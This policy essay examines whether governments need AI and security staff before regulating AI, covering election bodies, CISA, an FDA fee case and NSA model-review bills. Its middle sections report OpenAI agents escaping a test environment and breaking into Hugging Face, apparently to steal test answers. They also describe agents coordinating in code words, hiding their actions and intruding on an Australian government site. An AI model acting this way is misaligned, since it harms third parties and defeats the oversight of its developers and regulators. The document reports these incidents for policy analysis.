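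The same researcher could do more at the EAC, which has even fewer commissioners. Staff there can still certify equipment, so a researcher could use AI to look for flaws in a machine before it reached voters. But if the researcher found a type of attack that the standards did not cover, the staff could not add a requirement to stop it. The current standards date from 2021, and earlier periods without a quorum notably delayed updates. What a new expert can achieve therefore depends heavily on what the law and the commissioners have already allowed the staff to do.

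### Britain's Electoral Commission

Britain's Electoral Commission is an example of an election body with sound legal arrangements but poor technical work. It regulates campaign finance and sets standards for how officials run elections, while local officials conduct the vote. Ministers cannot dismiss its commissioners by email, the way the White House did at the EAC, because removing one requires a request from the House of Commons.

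Hackers broke into the UK Electoral Commission's systems in August 2021, and nobody noticed until October 2022. They could access copies of the electoral registers containing the names and addresses of about 40 million people. In 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, reprimanded the commission for failing to install security updates released months before the attack and for managing its passwords badly.

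To prevent this, the commission needed a competent systems administrator with the time and authority to install updates, not an AI researcher. AI makes this work more urgent because attackers can use it to search for unpatched systems quickly. The FEC's auditors found a similar weakness, so the two bodies share a technical problem even though only one is unable to vote.

### Specialists, training or a shared unit

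Placing a specialist in every election body would give each one somebody who knew its systems and was there on election day, but it would be very expensive. At $270,000 a year each, the figure used earlier for CAISI, one specialist per state would cost $13.5 million a year, about 30% of the 2026 federal grants for election security. One for each of the country's roughly 10,000 local election offices would cost $2.7 billion.

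Unstable funding makes even the state posts hard to fill. The grants were $380 million in 2018, nothing in 2021, $15 million in 2025 and $45 million in 2026, according to the Center for Tech and Civic Life's *FY27 Appropriations Form Sample Responses* (2026). The president's budget includes no money for them in 2027. A House bill would cut them by two-thirds and the EAC's budget by almost 30%, according to Representative Steny Hoyer, quoted in News From The States. A state could hardly promise a security engineer a career with such unpredictable funding. Large states can afford their own specialists, but a rural county whose clerk also issues marriage licenses has little use for a full-time AI expert.

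Training is cheaper and reaches more people. The EAC trained over 3,400 state and local officials in 2025 and has more than 35 training videos on subjects such as audits, accessibility and keeping an election running when systems fail. Training can teach a clerk to call back a suspicious caller, print a paper copy of the voter list and report a strange login, but not to repair a hacked database. The EAC's figure also doesn't measure whether the people it trained later handled incidents better. A surprise exercise, with a fake call from the secretary of state, would be a better measure.

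The remaining option is one expert unit that lends staff to the others. It could employ people whom no single county could keep busy, such as voting-machine testers, security engineers and a researcher who understands persuasion experiments. They would apply the lessons of each incident in the next state. The main practical weakness is that every state holds its general election on the same day. A 15-person unit could test equipment and databases all year, but it couldn't send someone to every state in the first week of November. Local officials would still need training to cope until help arrived.

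CISA used to provide much of this. It tried to break into state systems to find weaknesses, ran exercises, briefed state officials on foreign hackers and paid for sensors that monitored election networks. Persuading states to share sensitive information had taken years. Then CISA lost about a third of its staff, and one election security expert called it "literally nonexistent" in elections from 2025 until mid-September 2026, according to ProPublica's *This Cybersecurity Agency Is Supposed to Protect U.S. Elections*. It had also stopped funding a center that trained local officials and monitored threats, as CBS News' *Trump administration firings raise concerns about vulnerability of election systems* reported. The 2027 budget request would eliminate its election security program, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Officials Asked Election Security Agency to Secretly Obtain and Hack*.

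A unit that answers to the president could also interfere in elections. ProPublica reported that a few months into Trump's second term, political appointees asked CISA to secretly obtain a voting machine, hack it and write up the findings for the White House. The appointees told CISA not to alert the manufacturer to any flaws. One former official feared that the White House would save the findings to discredit a result it disliked. The account comes from two unnamed former officials, and neither CISA nor its parent department answered ProPublica's questions.

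Governments have good reasons to hack voting machines to test them, but testers normally report a flaw to the manufacturer so it can be fixed. Keeping the flaw secret would have left voters exposed and given one side a ready-made reason to dispute the count. CISA's staff told the appointees that the request was impossible, partly because the people who could have done it had just lost their jobs. A better-staffed agency would have been better able to carry out the plan, so hiring experts can increase the danger if nothing limits what their superiors may ask of them.

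A board divided between the parties gives less protection than it once did, because Trump removed every remaining EAC commissioner. But the rule requiring commissioners' votes still limits the executive, since it stops the White House from having the equipment standards rewritten, just as it stops staff from improving them. Trump had ordered the EAC to revise those standards and to require proof of citizenship on the federal voter registration form. After the firings, some people feared that he would use the leaderless commission to decertify machines before the midterms. According to Democracy Docket's *Federal voting commission says it can't change rules after Trump sacked leadership*, a commission memo may have eased those fears by concluding that staff could not adopt or update policies without commissioners.

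A shared unit would be safer if the states owned it jointly. Fifteen people at $270,000 each would cost about $4 million a year, or $81,000 per state. Officials from both parties could sit on its board. Its contracts could let it test a system only at a state's request and require it to report flaws to the state and the manufacturer at the same time. State politicians might also be tempted to misuse the unit, but none would control it alone. The states could buy their own network sensors, as some did after CISA withdrew, but they would still need the federal government for intelligence on foreign hackers. Some state officials no longer trust CISA enough to give it information in return, because the administration declassified material they had shared in confidence.

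## How staff shortages affect security

A national government's shortage of AI experts can become a security problem in four steps. Officials learn of a danger late because nobody on their staff is looking for it. They then depend on the AI company's own account of what happened. They respond slowly because they first have to find people who understand the problem. If nobody establishes the cause, the same thing can happen again. Some states bought their own network sensors when CISA stopped helping with elections, but a national government can't replace missing AI experts as easily.

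Two events in 2026 help test this argument: OpenAI's models broke into another company, and Britain's benefits ministry was attacked. The argument fits the first event better, but even there, AI researchers were only part of what governments lacked.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI relaxed the usual safeguards on several of its models to test how well they could hack. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an AI hosting company, apparently to steal answers to the test. They had been getting into other systems for two months without anyone realizing, according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times story carried by The Indian Express.

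The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models lasted from July 11 to 13. On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an outside AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, then told Hugging Face the next day and went public on July 21 (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*).

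Governments seem to have learned who was responsible from OpenAI. European Commission officials said OpenAI had informed them before its announcement (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). An unnamed source said the company had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach (Business Standard, *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had been briefed by July 23 (CNA, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*). It is less clear when British ministers found out. In September the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was still asking them what reporting requirements applied to such incidents.

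More experts in government would probably not have noticed the Hugging Face break-in any sooner, since OpenAI's own staff had missed it. But other signs were public. Between May 11 and July 2, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for software developers to leave results and tips for one another. Four outside researchers later counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The last of those edits came nine days before the break-in. A government team watching for this kind of activity might have spotted it in time to question OpenAI. That is easier to say in hindsight, but it is the best evidence here that a lack of experts delayed a warning.

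Australia waited much longer. On June 18 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into restricted files on a government health statistics website. OpenAI discovered this on August 11 and told the agency responsible, Services Australia, on September 10 by emailing an inbox for reports of security flaws. Services Australia took another five days to notify the country's cyber intelligence agency, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026).

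OpenAI was responsible for the 30 days between its discovery and its email, but the Australian government also failed to notice for 84 days that an intruder had written files to its server. A better monitoring team might have caught that without knowing anything about language models, though nobody has shown that Services Australia was short of staff. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s AI agent couldn’t find the data it wanted*, Transluce, an independent AI oversight lab, flagged three of four related incidents before OpenAI confirmed them. People outside a company can therefore find such cases if they have the right skills.

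AISI shows what a well-staffed government body can do. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during its own cyber tests. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026) reports that agents had acted against real people or organizations on the internet in 10 of the 122 runs. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly", although AISI called some of the activity "sustained". AISI's staff could see what the agents were doing because they were running the test. They would not have had that view of a test at OpenAI. An institute that runs dangerous tests also creates some of the risk it has to detect.

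### Investigating on the company's terms

OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, investigate the Hugging Face incident. They could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they spent six days. OpenAI limited them to logs from the week of the break-in, out of two months of activity. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, said they had seen "only a small part" of what happened, and thought the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems was probably more important.

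METR's 91-page report was still the fullest account available. The researchers had more than 1,000 extremely long transcripts to read, so they used AI to help. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. The researchers did not understand how the agents had organized themselves until the last day of their review. A regulator that used AI to read a company's logs would need staff who could notice when the AI was being too credulous.

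METR had the expertise but no right to stay longer or see more. Government scientists without legal power would have had to accept similar terms. Inspectors with legal power but no expertise could have taken all the transcripts and then struggled to understand them, partly because the agents had developed their own code words.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, but the company makes the first judgment about what to report. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* explains that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident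 was reportable but that future ones may not be. If companies and the AI Office disagree about how serious an incident is, the office will need people who can assess it independently.

In the United States, reporting such incidents is voluntary. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had missed signs of the escape and that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The lawsuit may eventually force the company to disclose more, but a similar incident could happen well before then.

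Three state lawmakers behind some of the first US laws on AI safety asked the leading developers to negotiate a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They turned to the companies because they thought that events were likely to move faster than government and that the labs "have the technical expertise". They wanted third parties to verify the pact and did not see it as a replacement for government action.

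### Hiring during a crisis

Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the White House had said it was monitoring the situation, and Trump had said he was looking at controls on AI. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, both blamed the limited response on the president's ties to the technology industry, according to The Korea Times' *Trump's tech ties blamed for AI inaction by MAGA Republicans, Democrats* (2026). If they were right, hiring more experts would have made little difference.

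But a lack of people could delay a government that wanted to act quickly. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity*, which the Institute for Law & AI republished, examined whether the US government could bring in outside specialists during an AI emergency, and described seven crises that could plausibly happen within two to five years.

| Scenario | What AI specialists would do |
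|---|---|
| A public model works out classified facts about US spy satellites from unclassified sources | Establish what it revealed and whether other models can do the same |
| A military warning system issues unreliable alerts and bypasses its human checkers | Find out why and restore human control |
| A foreign state has hidden a backdoor in an AI system that helps run critical infrastructure | Find the backdoor while keeping the infrastructure running |
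| A US intelligence agency's hacking agent escapes from a test and copies itself across the internet | Identify the copies and help cut off their computing power |
| Hackers steal a model that is good at biological design and put it online | Assess the danger and tighten security at other companies |
| An attacker gets around a model's safeguards and uses it to create a new pathogen | Trace the model's role and strengthen its safeguards |
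| An AI agent at a drug company designs a toxic chemical and tries to get it into a reservoir | Shut down the agent and look for others like it |

The escaped hacking agent resembles the Hugging Face incident, although the models in that incident belonged to a company, OpenAI, and are not reported to have copied themselves. The list is weaker evidence that governments need AI specialists, because the researchers started from suggestions by people who work in AI security and included only crises in which AI specialists could substantially help. The scenarios are more useful for planning, since they show what work an emergency team might have to do and which categories in the study's typology of AI security talent it would need.

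Most people who could do this work are outside government. The researchers found small, overstretched teams at CAISI, the national laboratories and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Frontier AI companies employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security, and others work at universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers, or independently. In July, the people who best understood OpenAI's models presumably worked for OpenAI. A government investigating the company could have borrowed experts from a competitor, but those experts might have owned shares in their employer, which might also have needed them to check its own models.

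The government also hires too slowly for an emergency. The researchers think a crisis would require specialists within days or weeks, but even the government's faster hiring methods routinely take three to six months. A Secret-level clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to especially sensitive intelligence can take six months to over a year.

If a federal agency had begun hiring an expert on July 21, that person would have started work between late October and late January. METR's researchers were at OpenAI's offices on July 29 and published their findings in late August. They could move quickly because they already had jobs at organizations that do this work, and OpenAI had agreed to let them in.

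The study's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps of specialists who would already have clearances, train together and leave their normal jobs in an emergency. A cheaper option is to put experts on standby contracts. According to the study, employing hundreds of specialists permanently at competitive salaries would cost too much. That seems right, but the government would still need permanent staff who knew enough about AI to notice a crisis and could decide which reservists to call, give them useful work and recognize when a reservist's employer had an interest in the outcome.

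### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, detected unusual activity on the night of Thursday, November 26, and had taken several online services down by the next day. On Saturday it confirmed a deliberate attempt to gain unauthorized access to its systems (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). Regular payments continued; the department makes about 2.5 million of them a day (LBC, *DWP cyber incident ‘probably an attack’, former UK technology chief says*). By November 30 the department had found no evidence that it had lost personal data, but investigators were still checking whether the attackers had accessed or removed any.

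The role of AI is less certain. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the "speed and nature of the activity" indicated that the attackers had used AI tools, according to Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI*. The government has not publicly identified the attackers, their tools or their methods, and International Business Times UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions that the government's assessment is not a completed forensic finding. Speed alone would be weak evidence, because hackers have long used ordinary software to automate attacks. Burnham may have seen better evidence that investigators can't yet publish.

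Burnham cited the attack on the DWP as a reason people must keep control of AI, at the same hearing where he quoted AISI's letter. But if criminals or a foreign state used AI in the attack, the AI may have done what its users wanted. Preventing such misuse is a different job from preventing a model from escaping its developer's control, and it needs partly different experts.

The attack doesn't fit the four steps well. The warning was not late. According to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, Narayan had said in October that a breach of British cyber defenses was "likely, if not inevitable". In early November the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents. The department did not need an AI company to learn of the attack, though investigators may need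 a company's logs if they find the attackers used its model.

Trevor Dearing of the security company Illumio praised the department for acting quickly, but said in ITPro's *DWP cyber attack* that turning services off often shows a limited ability to contain an intruder. Public networks are large and full of old systems, so staff who can't tell how far an attacker has got may have to shut everything down. Dividing such a network into sections and replacing its oldest parts takes years of engineering. Burnham has ordered an expert-led review at the department and a rapid assessment of defenses across government, so it is too early to say whether ministers will learn from the attack.

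### The shortage of ordinary security staff

The NCSC's November assessment supports the objection that governments need good security engineers more than AI researchers. It found a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were connecting AI models to ordinary hacking tools so the models could plan an attack, examine the results and try again. According to International Business Times UK's summary, the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the tools gave them no abilities that ordinary hackers lacked. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

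Many remedies for these familiar weaknesses are well known. Staff can install updates, limit who may log in, keep backups and watch for strange activity. Narayan said in October that a government service that monitors for weaknesses had cut the average time to fix them from 50 days to eight, according to ANI. Two government pilots also used frontier AI models to find and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities.

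Hugging Face also had ordinary security weaknesses. Avcioglu reported that OpenAI's models found login credentials exposed on the internet. KTVU reported that they also used a previously unknown flaw, so no update was available to fix it. Good security might have stopped or slowed the models, but it could not have guaranteed that they would fail.

The objection is therefore right about most attacks and most jobs. A ministry that can afford one more specialist should usually hire a security engineer before an AI researcher. But better security at Hugging Face would not have helped anyone learn why OpenAI's models attacked it, whether they would attack someone else, or whether OpenAI's repairs had worked. The Australian case makes these questions more pressing, because that agent was collecting health statistics and had not been told to hack anything. Governments need a few AI researchers to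 answer such questions, and far more engineers to protect their networks in the meantime.

The United States has lost many of the people who do ordinary security work. Cuts at CISA since early 2025 would leave the agency with roughly 2,300 employees to help protect power grids, hospitals and water systems against faster attacks.

Congress may restore some of this capacity. A Senate proposal released on November 12 would give CISA about $2.68 billion for fiscal 2027, $77 million (3%) more than in 2026. It includes over $60 million to hire people for critical positions and at least $5 million for AI-assisted security testing, according to MeriTalk. At $270,000 per employee, the figure used earlier for CAISI, $60 million would pay for about 220 people for a year. If CISA could recruit them, they would replace about a fifth of those who left. The proposal would also require a cybersecurity adviser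 for each state and territory. These advisers might help small water utilities more than another AI laboratory in Washington would.

### Learning from incidents

Companies had plenty of warning that their agents could misbehave. In May 2026, METR described 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by escaping from a test environment or hiding what they had done. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that after the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, because they may learn from the logs what an agent did but not how training produced the behavior.

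Companies have learned some lessons themselves. OpenAI promised stricter network restrictions and better monitoring, and Anthropic checked more than 141,000 test runs and found three break-ins by its own models. But companies also decide which failures to publish. According to The Indian Express' *An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. Why does it matter?*, OpenAI described six cases of unexpected behavior in mid-September but left out the Australian intrusion, which it had discovered a month earlier. The Australian investigation may have justified the delay, but other governments could not check their own websites for a similar intrusion until Australia's prime minister announced it.

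The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to examine significant incidents affecting US organizations, identify their causes and recommend ways to prevent them. Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the bill on November 18. A majority of the board would have to approve each investigation. The board could not make or enforce rules, and its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

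This restraint may make engineers more candid with the board, but a company could also ignore the board's recommendations. The bill's rules on access to information may matter more than the board's lack of enforcement powers. If a company could limit investigators to six days and one week of logs, as OpenAI did with METR, the board might produce another incomplete report. Placing the board inside CISA would also put it under an understaffed agency that answers to the president.

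Like the BRIDGE AI Act, the bill will expire in January unless Congress passes it. Outside specialists whom CISA recruited under that act could help with the board's investigations, except those of their own employers. The board would therefore need at least a few permanent AI experts.

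## Whether hiring should come before new regulation

The incident board in the ROOT CAUSE Act would need permanent AI experts as well as access to company records, and Congress could provide either one first. Supporters of the staff-first claim would start with the experts. Their argument has five premises:

1. Rules work only as well as the staff who apply them.
2. Agencies lack those staff.
3. Rules passed too early do harm that is hard to undo.
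4. Governments can hire the staff without new rules.
5. Waiting costs less than acting early.

Premises 1 and 2 are reasons to hire quickly, but a government could do that while writing a law. Only premises 3, 4 and 5 are reasons to delay the law.

### How much depends on staff

Premise 1 is nearly true for rules that require officials to judge a model. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but too few of its engineers were close enough to the work to see why it should.

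Other rules depend less on the agency. If a company has to publish its safety policy, customers, journalists and competitors can read it even if no official does. A state attorney general can also sue over harm and pay for expert witnesses, as California's may have to do in its case against OpenAI.

An agency can punish large companies without an unusual number of PhDs. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, ranked US agencies by the share of their employees with doctorates and by their large fines against S&P 500 companies since 2000. The Securities and Exchange Commission was at the top for fines but only at the 73rd percentile for doctorates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was at the 88th percentile for doctorates and the 48th for fines. But the ranking was meant for finding case studies and can't show whether expertise improves safety.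 An agency that regulates few S&P 500 companies will also rank low on fines, however expert its staff.

Premise 2 is hard to dispute outside Britain. CAISI probably has fewer than 80 employees, and the EU's AI safety unit has about 40. But whether 40 people are too few depends on their duties under the law, and people who argue for hiring first rarely say how many would be enough. Without a number, opponents of a law can always say that the agency isn't ready.

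### The case for caution

When the White House asked the public about AI policy, the economist Robin Hanson advised it to do nothing. He would neither subsidize AI nor write special rules for it, and would leave any harms to ordinary law and liability. He has proposals that he thinks would be better than nothing, such as insurance against robots taking people's jobs, but he left them out because he expected officials to treat any answer as a yes or no on whether AI is a problem. He thought that if the public became convinced it was, lobbyists, agency staff and think tanks would fight over the response with little evidence about what works.

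Hanson argues that governments do best with services such as water and roads, which people have long experience with and can easily judge. He says governments do worse with nuclear energy, zoning and medicine, where people have less experience or the benefits are harder to see. In these respects, AI is more like nuclear energy than water.

This argument weakens the staff-first claim because it also counts against hiring. Hanson doubts that anyone has a proven record of dealing with AI problems, so an agency may have no proven experts to recruit. If he is right that elites will set the policy regardless, they can ignore the staff too. The best reply is that people gain experience by doing the work. AISI's testers knew little about how models attack simulated networks until they built some of these networks, and a government that did nothing would still know little.

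Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, doubts that politicians have better incentives than companies. A farmer about to retire still looks after the soil, because ruining it would lower the price of the farm. Similarly, a company's share price reflects what investors expect it to earn in the future. A politician in a final term has nothing comparable to sell, and so has less reason to care what happens afterwards.

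The farm example works because the farmer bears the cost of ruining the soil. AI companies might not bear most of the cost of a disaster. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage, its shareholders could lose at most $1 trillion, so even a perfectly accurate share price would not reflect four-fifths of the harm. Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways, and asks whether we can rely on governments to improve them.

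Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Tabarrok that regulation often goes wrong but that having none would be worse. He compared it to operating on a patient who will probably die otherwise. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, distrusts this reasoning because he thinks the best hope for someone who believes disaster is nearly certain is that they are mistaken, so they should avoid drastic actions that could make things worse in that case. Ngo's objection is strong against a government takeover of AI development. It is much weaker against what Kokotajlo called his minimal proposal, which would make companies tell the public what their internal systems can do and why they believe those systems are safe.

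Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, made the best argument for premise 3 in a 2025 interview with Wiblin. He said regulation "invites path dependency", meaning that early choices limit later ones. For example, a rule meant to stop rogue AI might eliminate open-source models. If the greater danger turned out to be a few companies with too much power, society would have lost one of its best protections against them. Ball also expects rules based on training compute to become outdated.

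But Ball doesn't oppose all early rules. He opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024 and supported its successor, SB 53, a year later. According to Wiblin, he had been impressed by the new abilities of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. So he changed his mind because of what the models could do, apparently not because California had hired more experts.

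AI rules have so far been fairly easy to undo or delay. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within days of taking office, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems before they took effect. A rule is harder to remove once an agency depends on it for funding, as happened with American drug regulation.

### The law that paid for drug reviewers

Companies need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new medicine in the United States. Between 1980 and 1992, they waited about two and a half years for it on average, according to Olson (2002). FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, a history of the law, attributes the delays to chronic understaffing and says the agency couldn't afford a computer for every reviewer. AIDS activists, other patients and drug companies complained about the delays.

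In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which charged drug companies fees that the FDA would use to hire reviewers and meet deadlines. *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports the results.

| | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff for drug and biologic reviews | 1,277 (1992) | 2,346 (2000) |
| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months (1993) | 14 months (2001) |
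| Median approval time, priority drugs | 21 months (1993) | 6 months (2001) |
| Full-time staff for everything else at the FDA | 7,736 (1992) | 6,571 (2000) |

The fees probably caused much of the drop in approval times, but not all of it, because approval times had been falling since the late 1980s. For standard drugs with a new active ingredient, they rose again, from about 13 months in 1998 to 20 months in 2001.

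Drug companies had a reason to accept the fees only because they couldn't sell a drug until the FDA had reviewed it. The FDA already had the power to keep drugs off the market, and the 1992 law mainly gave it money and deadlines. A supporter of the staff-first claim could therefore cite the law as a success for hiring, and as evidence for premise 4, that governments can hire staff without new rules. But nobody has to wait for CAISI, so no company loses sales when CAISI is short of staff, and Congress gave it the same $10 million three years in a row.

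The case also shows that an agency can wait years for the budget it needs to carry out its legal duties. The FDA had at least a decade of long delays before Congress acted. A government that passes an AI law and assumes the money will follow could face similar delays.

The fees also had drawbacks. Total staffing at the FDA barely changed, so the agency added drug reviewers by cutting back on other work, including inspections of medical device makers. The law required the FDA to keep spending its own budget on drug reviews, and Congress often didn't provide money for pay raises, so managers cut elsewhere. GAO found that some reviewers may have skipped training to meet the deadlines, and that turnover was high. Preparing for and holding one comprehensive meeting with a drug company could take FDA staff between 125 and 545 hours.

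An agency can also meet a deadline without finishing its work. The FDA could meet its target by sending the company a letter listing problems with the application, which started another round of review. The share of standard applications approved in the first round fell from 54% in 1998 to 37% in 2001.

Critics think the fees made the FDA dependent on the industry, which is one way the capture that von Knebel describes can happen. Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that the agency had a reason to lower its standards so that companies would keep supporting the fees. It pointed out that the FDA later withdrew 5.34% of the drugs approved between 1997 and 2000 for safety reasons, compared with 1.56% of those approved from 1993 to 1996. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both periods came after the law and few drugs were withdrawn. When GAO compared the eight years before the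 law with the eight years after it, the rate rose only from 3.10% to 3.47%, and the FDA denied that this was a real increase.

The evidence of financial dependence is stronger. Fees paid for 7% of drug review spending in 1993 and almost half in 2001. In fiscal 2025 they made up over 70% of the FDA's budget for human drugs, according to *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*. Every five years the FDA and the industry negotiate in private over how to use the money. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* cites earlier research suggesting that these negotiations increased the industry's influence and lowered scientific standards.

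The law expires every five years, but that may not keep a mistake from becoming permanent, because Congress could hardly let the law lapse now without finding another way to pay most of the FDA's drug reviewers. An AI law with an expiry date could have the same problem if fees paid for the agency's staff. Congress could limit the danger by capping the share of the budget that comes from fees, and by setting deadlines itself instead of letting the agency negotiate them with the companies.

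### Hiring without legal power

AISI shows that a government can hire good technical staff without first passing an AI law. Supporters of earlier regulation reply that more experts would join a body with real powers. That is plausible, since people generally want their work to have an effect, but the EU AI Office has had trouble recruiting despite its powers.

The argument about access is better, because AISI could not test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and hiring more testers would not have changed that.

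The United States has been trying voluntary access since June 2, 2026, when Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Companies could choose to give the government access to the models most capable of hacking for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order ruled out mandatory licensing. It also required the federal personnel agency to expand the Tech Force's recruitment of cybersecurity specialists. It therefore called for more hiring without imposing new legal duties on AI companies, much as advocates of the staff-first claim recommend.

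The government finished the details by early August but kept them secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results or say who had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

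Several critics doubt that it is voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the order had created a licensing system in practice, because the administration had restricted access to Anthropic's Fable and then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few US companies. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reached the same conclusion from the left. Just Security, a legal publication, noted that the administration could not lawfully impose mandatory approval without authority from an existing or new law.

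If these critics are right, the order weakens the case for waiting to regulate. A government that postpones a law may still control AI companies informally, without a published standard that a company could meet or challenge. Hiring more testers would not fix that. The order also gives the National Security Agency (NSA) a large role with little outside oversight. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it.

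### The American AI Security Act

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complained on the day of the order that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). On November 10 he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make reviews mandatory.

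| | June executive order | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Voluntary | Mandatory for models the rules cover |
| Dangers | Hacking | Hacking and chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
| Length of review | Up to 30 days | 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 |
| Power over release | None on paper | The company must generally follow the NSA's recommendations |
| Major changes to a model | No separate provision | Another review |

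MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules and the NSA would review the models. Companies would have to provide the model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. If the NSA missed the deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Gottheimer says outside testers can help companies but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes him as saying that the aim is not to stop AI.

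So how many reviewers would the NSA need to keep up? The answer depends on three assumptions, none of which comes from the bill:

- Five companies each release three new models a year and make two major updates to each, for a total of 15 new models and 30 updates.
- A new model takes a ten-person team one month, or 10 person-months. An update takes half as much work.
- Each person spends ten months a year on reviews, and the other two on leave, training and building new tests.

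New models would take 15 × 10 = 150 person-months a year, and updates would take 30 × 5 = 150. The total is 300, so the NSA would need 300 ÷ 10 = 30 people, including the lawyers and managers on the teams.

| Change to the assumptions | People needed |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| No update is large enough to need a review | 15 |
| AI tools halve the work | 15 |
| Staff lose a quarter of their time to two-year terms | 40 |
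| Companies release twice as many models and updates | 60 |

Thirty people could keep up with the average workload, but AI companies often release models close together. If all five companies submitted a new model and an update in the same month, the NSA would have 75 person-months of work. Thirty people could do 60 of those within the 60-day limit, assuming nobody took leave and nothing else arrived, which would leave the equivalent of one new model and one update unfinished. Finishing everything would take 38 people in 60 days, or 75 people in 30 days.

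Under this bill, if the NSA had too few staff, companies would release models before it had finished reviewing them. The queue could not keep growing, because models would leave it when their deadlines passed. With 20 people, the NSA could do only two-thirds of the work.

A staff of thirty is small and would cost $8.1 million a year, plus computing, at the $270,000 per person used earlier for CAISI. Getting them security clearances could be harder than paying them. If the NSA had to hire everyone from scratch and that took nine months, about 11 new models and 22 updates would go without a proper review. That is the best argument here for hiring first. But the NSA already employs people with clearances, and it could recruit more while the Commerce Department wrote the rules. Congress could pass the law without waiting for the staff, and delay the first reviews.

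The release clause protects companies from a slow government, but it also removes the pressure that got the FDA its reviewers. An AI company would lose nothing if the NSA missed a deadline, and might prefer that it did. If the company had to wait for the review to finish, it would have a strong reason to ask Congress for more reviewers. Congress could choose something in between, such as letting the company release the model to a limited group of customers after a missed deadline.

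### What waiting costs

METR measures AI progress by the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software-related tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models can now handle tasks of up to 27 hours.

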